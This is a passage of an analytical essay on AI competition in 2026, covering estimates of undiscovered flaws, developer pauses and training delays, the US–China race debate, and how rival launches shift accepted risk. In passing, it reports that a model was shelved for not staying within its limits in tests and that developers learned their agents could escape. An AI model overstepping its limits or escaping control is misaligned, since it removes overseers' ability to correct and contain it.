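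Comparing the flaws found by two separate reviews gives an estimate of how many are left. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and another, working separately, finds 5, of which only 1 is on the first team's list. The first team seems to find about a fifth of the flaws, so there are probably about 100, of which about 76 are still unfound. If all 5 of the second team's flaws had been on the first team's list, few would be left. Outsiders could judge whether a developer's confidence was justified much better if it published the overlap between separate reviews than if it said only that it had fixed everything it found.

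### Slowing down, and refusing to

Several developers slowed down in 2026, which would be difficult for someone caught up in the race. Employees of frontier developers had called for a slower pace in a July open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models. On 12 September Amodei published his first essay, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed slower development within nine hours. Later that month OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

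Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had put off the main stage of training its next model from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei, its CEO, said no incident had prompted the decision. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. The company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January, and would wait 14 days before using any new leading model to help improve later ones.

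People disagree about how much these steps would set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are only a few months apart. It would be half of a three-month lead. But Lifland estimates, using his model, that the delay in training would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He expects a longer delay from the 14-day wait, which might push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress.

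Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. It adds that the essay presented the delay as news five weeks after the prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month, and that Anthropic released new models in September and November as usual. The blog concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real. Moving 100 engineers is also a more convincing sign of worry than an essay, because those engineers could have been building products.

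OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). An 11-day pause can't have set OpenAI back much compared with a lead of several months. Still, OpenAI stopped when it had reason to, and restarted only after looking for more bad news, which people in an implemental mindset are thought to avoid.

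In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This isn't evidence of overconfidence. A company sure of its safeguards would have no need to drop the promise, because it would never expect to have to pause. The change makes more sense if Anthropic thought it might one day lack adequate safeguards and didn't want to stop while a rival carried on.

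Companies also lobby against rules that resemble the ones they recommend. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. OpenAI may have objected to the details, or it may have been telling the public one thing and legislators another. In the second case, its public warnings are a poor guide to how worried it is.

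Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, ETV Bharat reported. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. He may have been confident that each company could look after its own safety. But a company that is trying to catch up has good reason to oppose a slowdown even if it is worried, because a slowdown could preserve the leaders' advantage. President Trump also played down calls for a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is about the prize, so we can't tell from it what he thinks the danger is.

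Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, gave a clearer reason. "We can't pause," he said in September, because China wouldn't, and if China pulled ahead "then nothing else matters". In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, his enmity is close to 1. Someone who believes this will accept a very high risk of disaster even if they estimate it correctly. Whether accepting that risk is reasonable depends on whether China is in the race.

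### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that it is far from clear that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy or the controls on technology of the nuclear arms race, and they don't think China is obviously talking or acting as if it wants to reach superintelligence first, at least in public. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge and calls the idea of such a race "the most dangerous fiction". He concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States have created and spread the idea almost alone.

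Some of these people may believe what they say, and others may be exaggerating on purpose. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than officials do and stand to gain from the policies they lobby for. The Air Force and its contractors were in a similar position during the missile gap debate.

Supporters of the race have a reasonable case too. Amodei estimates that Chinese developers are only six to twelve months behind. The founder of DeepSeek said in 2024 that its goal was AGI, and the head of Alibaba said in 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. Amodei thinks that authoritarian states must not build very advanced AI first. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, argued that a healthy American lead would make the technology safer, because the United States could use part of the lead to work on alignment at the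 critical moment. He said it could then negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Chinese companies can be close to American ones, and want to overtake them, without the Chinese government having decided to race for superintelligence and use it to dominate the world. The government's published plans have put more weight on spreading AI through the economy. A good Chinese model is therefore evidence that China is close, but it is weak evidence of what China's leaders want or whether they would refuse to slow down. Bessent's argument depends on the claim that they would refuse, which has the least evidence of the three.

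US export policy is also hard to reconcile with his argument. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China and has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip there under certain conditions. A government that believed nothing else mattered if China pulled ahead would be unlikely to do this. But officials disagree with one another, chip companies lobby, and some people think China would develop its own chips faster if it couldn't buy American ones.

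Aschenbrenner's argument is consistent with the models in one respect: a larger lead allows a team to be more careful. But the argument also requires that the lead be long enough and that the leader use it for safety when the time comes. Amodei says that an extra year or two would help greatly, but he puts the US lead over China at a year at most. By his own figures, the United States couldn't safely take the time he wants unless China also slowed down or fell further behind. He proposes seeking an agreement with China while keeping export controls. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

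If American leaders have overestimated how much China wants to race, that is threat inflation. However, China may still decide to race if it concludes that the United States is racing.

### When a rival draws near

No published data appear to show a developer's estimate of its own safety changing because a rival drew near. There are no before-and-after probabilities from the same people about the same system. The record does include leaders' reactions on several occasions when a rival suddenly looked closer.

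In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that rivalled OpenAI's at a much lower price. Altman wrote that OpenAI would "obviously" deliver much better models and would bring some releases forward. A few days later he said on Reddit that OpenAI would keep a smaller lead than in previous years, so he still sounded sure of staying ahead. When Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on many tests that November, he warned staff in a memo to expect a rough period. In December he declared a "code red" and put off other projects to improve ChatGPT. He also reportedly told staff that a forthcoming model did better than Google's in internal tests. The memos may not fully reflect his private views, since a chief executive has to keep up morale, but they are closer to alarm than to overconfidence.

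Companies have been more explicit about accepting greater risk. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, *The New York Times* reported on a presentation in which Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take in releasing AI. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to check first that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. Anthropic's change in February 2026 also made its caution depend on its lead over competitors. All three companies described a change in the risk they would accept, as the models of rational risk-taking predict, and none claimed that its technology had become safer because a competitor was close.

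This doesn't rule out a change in belief. Companies write policies deliberately and lawyers check them, so policies are unlikely to show a bias that people don't notice in themselves. If an engineer interprets a worrying test result more favorably in the week after a rival's launch, such documents won't show it. The autumn of 2026 isn't a clean test either. OpenAI and Anthropic became more openly worried about safety while they were competing closely, but they had just learned that their agents could escape.

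Developers could now easily find out whether a rival's launch changes how their staff judge risk. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts with much the same access as employees. Each month, these evaluators could confidentially ask staff for the probability that the next model will cause a serious incident within 90 days of release, and for the highest probability at which they would still release it. Rivals launch major models every few weeks, so within a year evaluators could compare answers from just before and just after many launches. OpenAI has said, according to NDTV Profit, that it will publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If other companies did the same, evaluators could check both how close a rival was and how close staff believed it to be.
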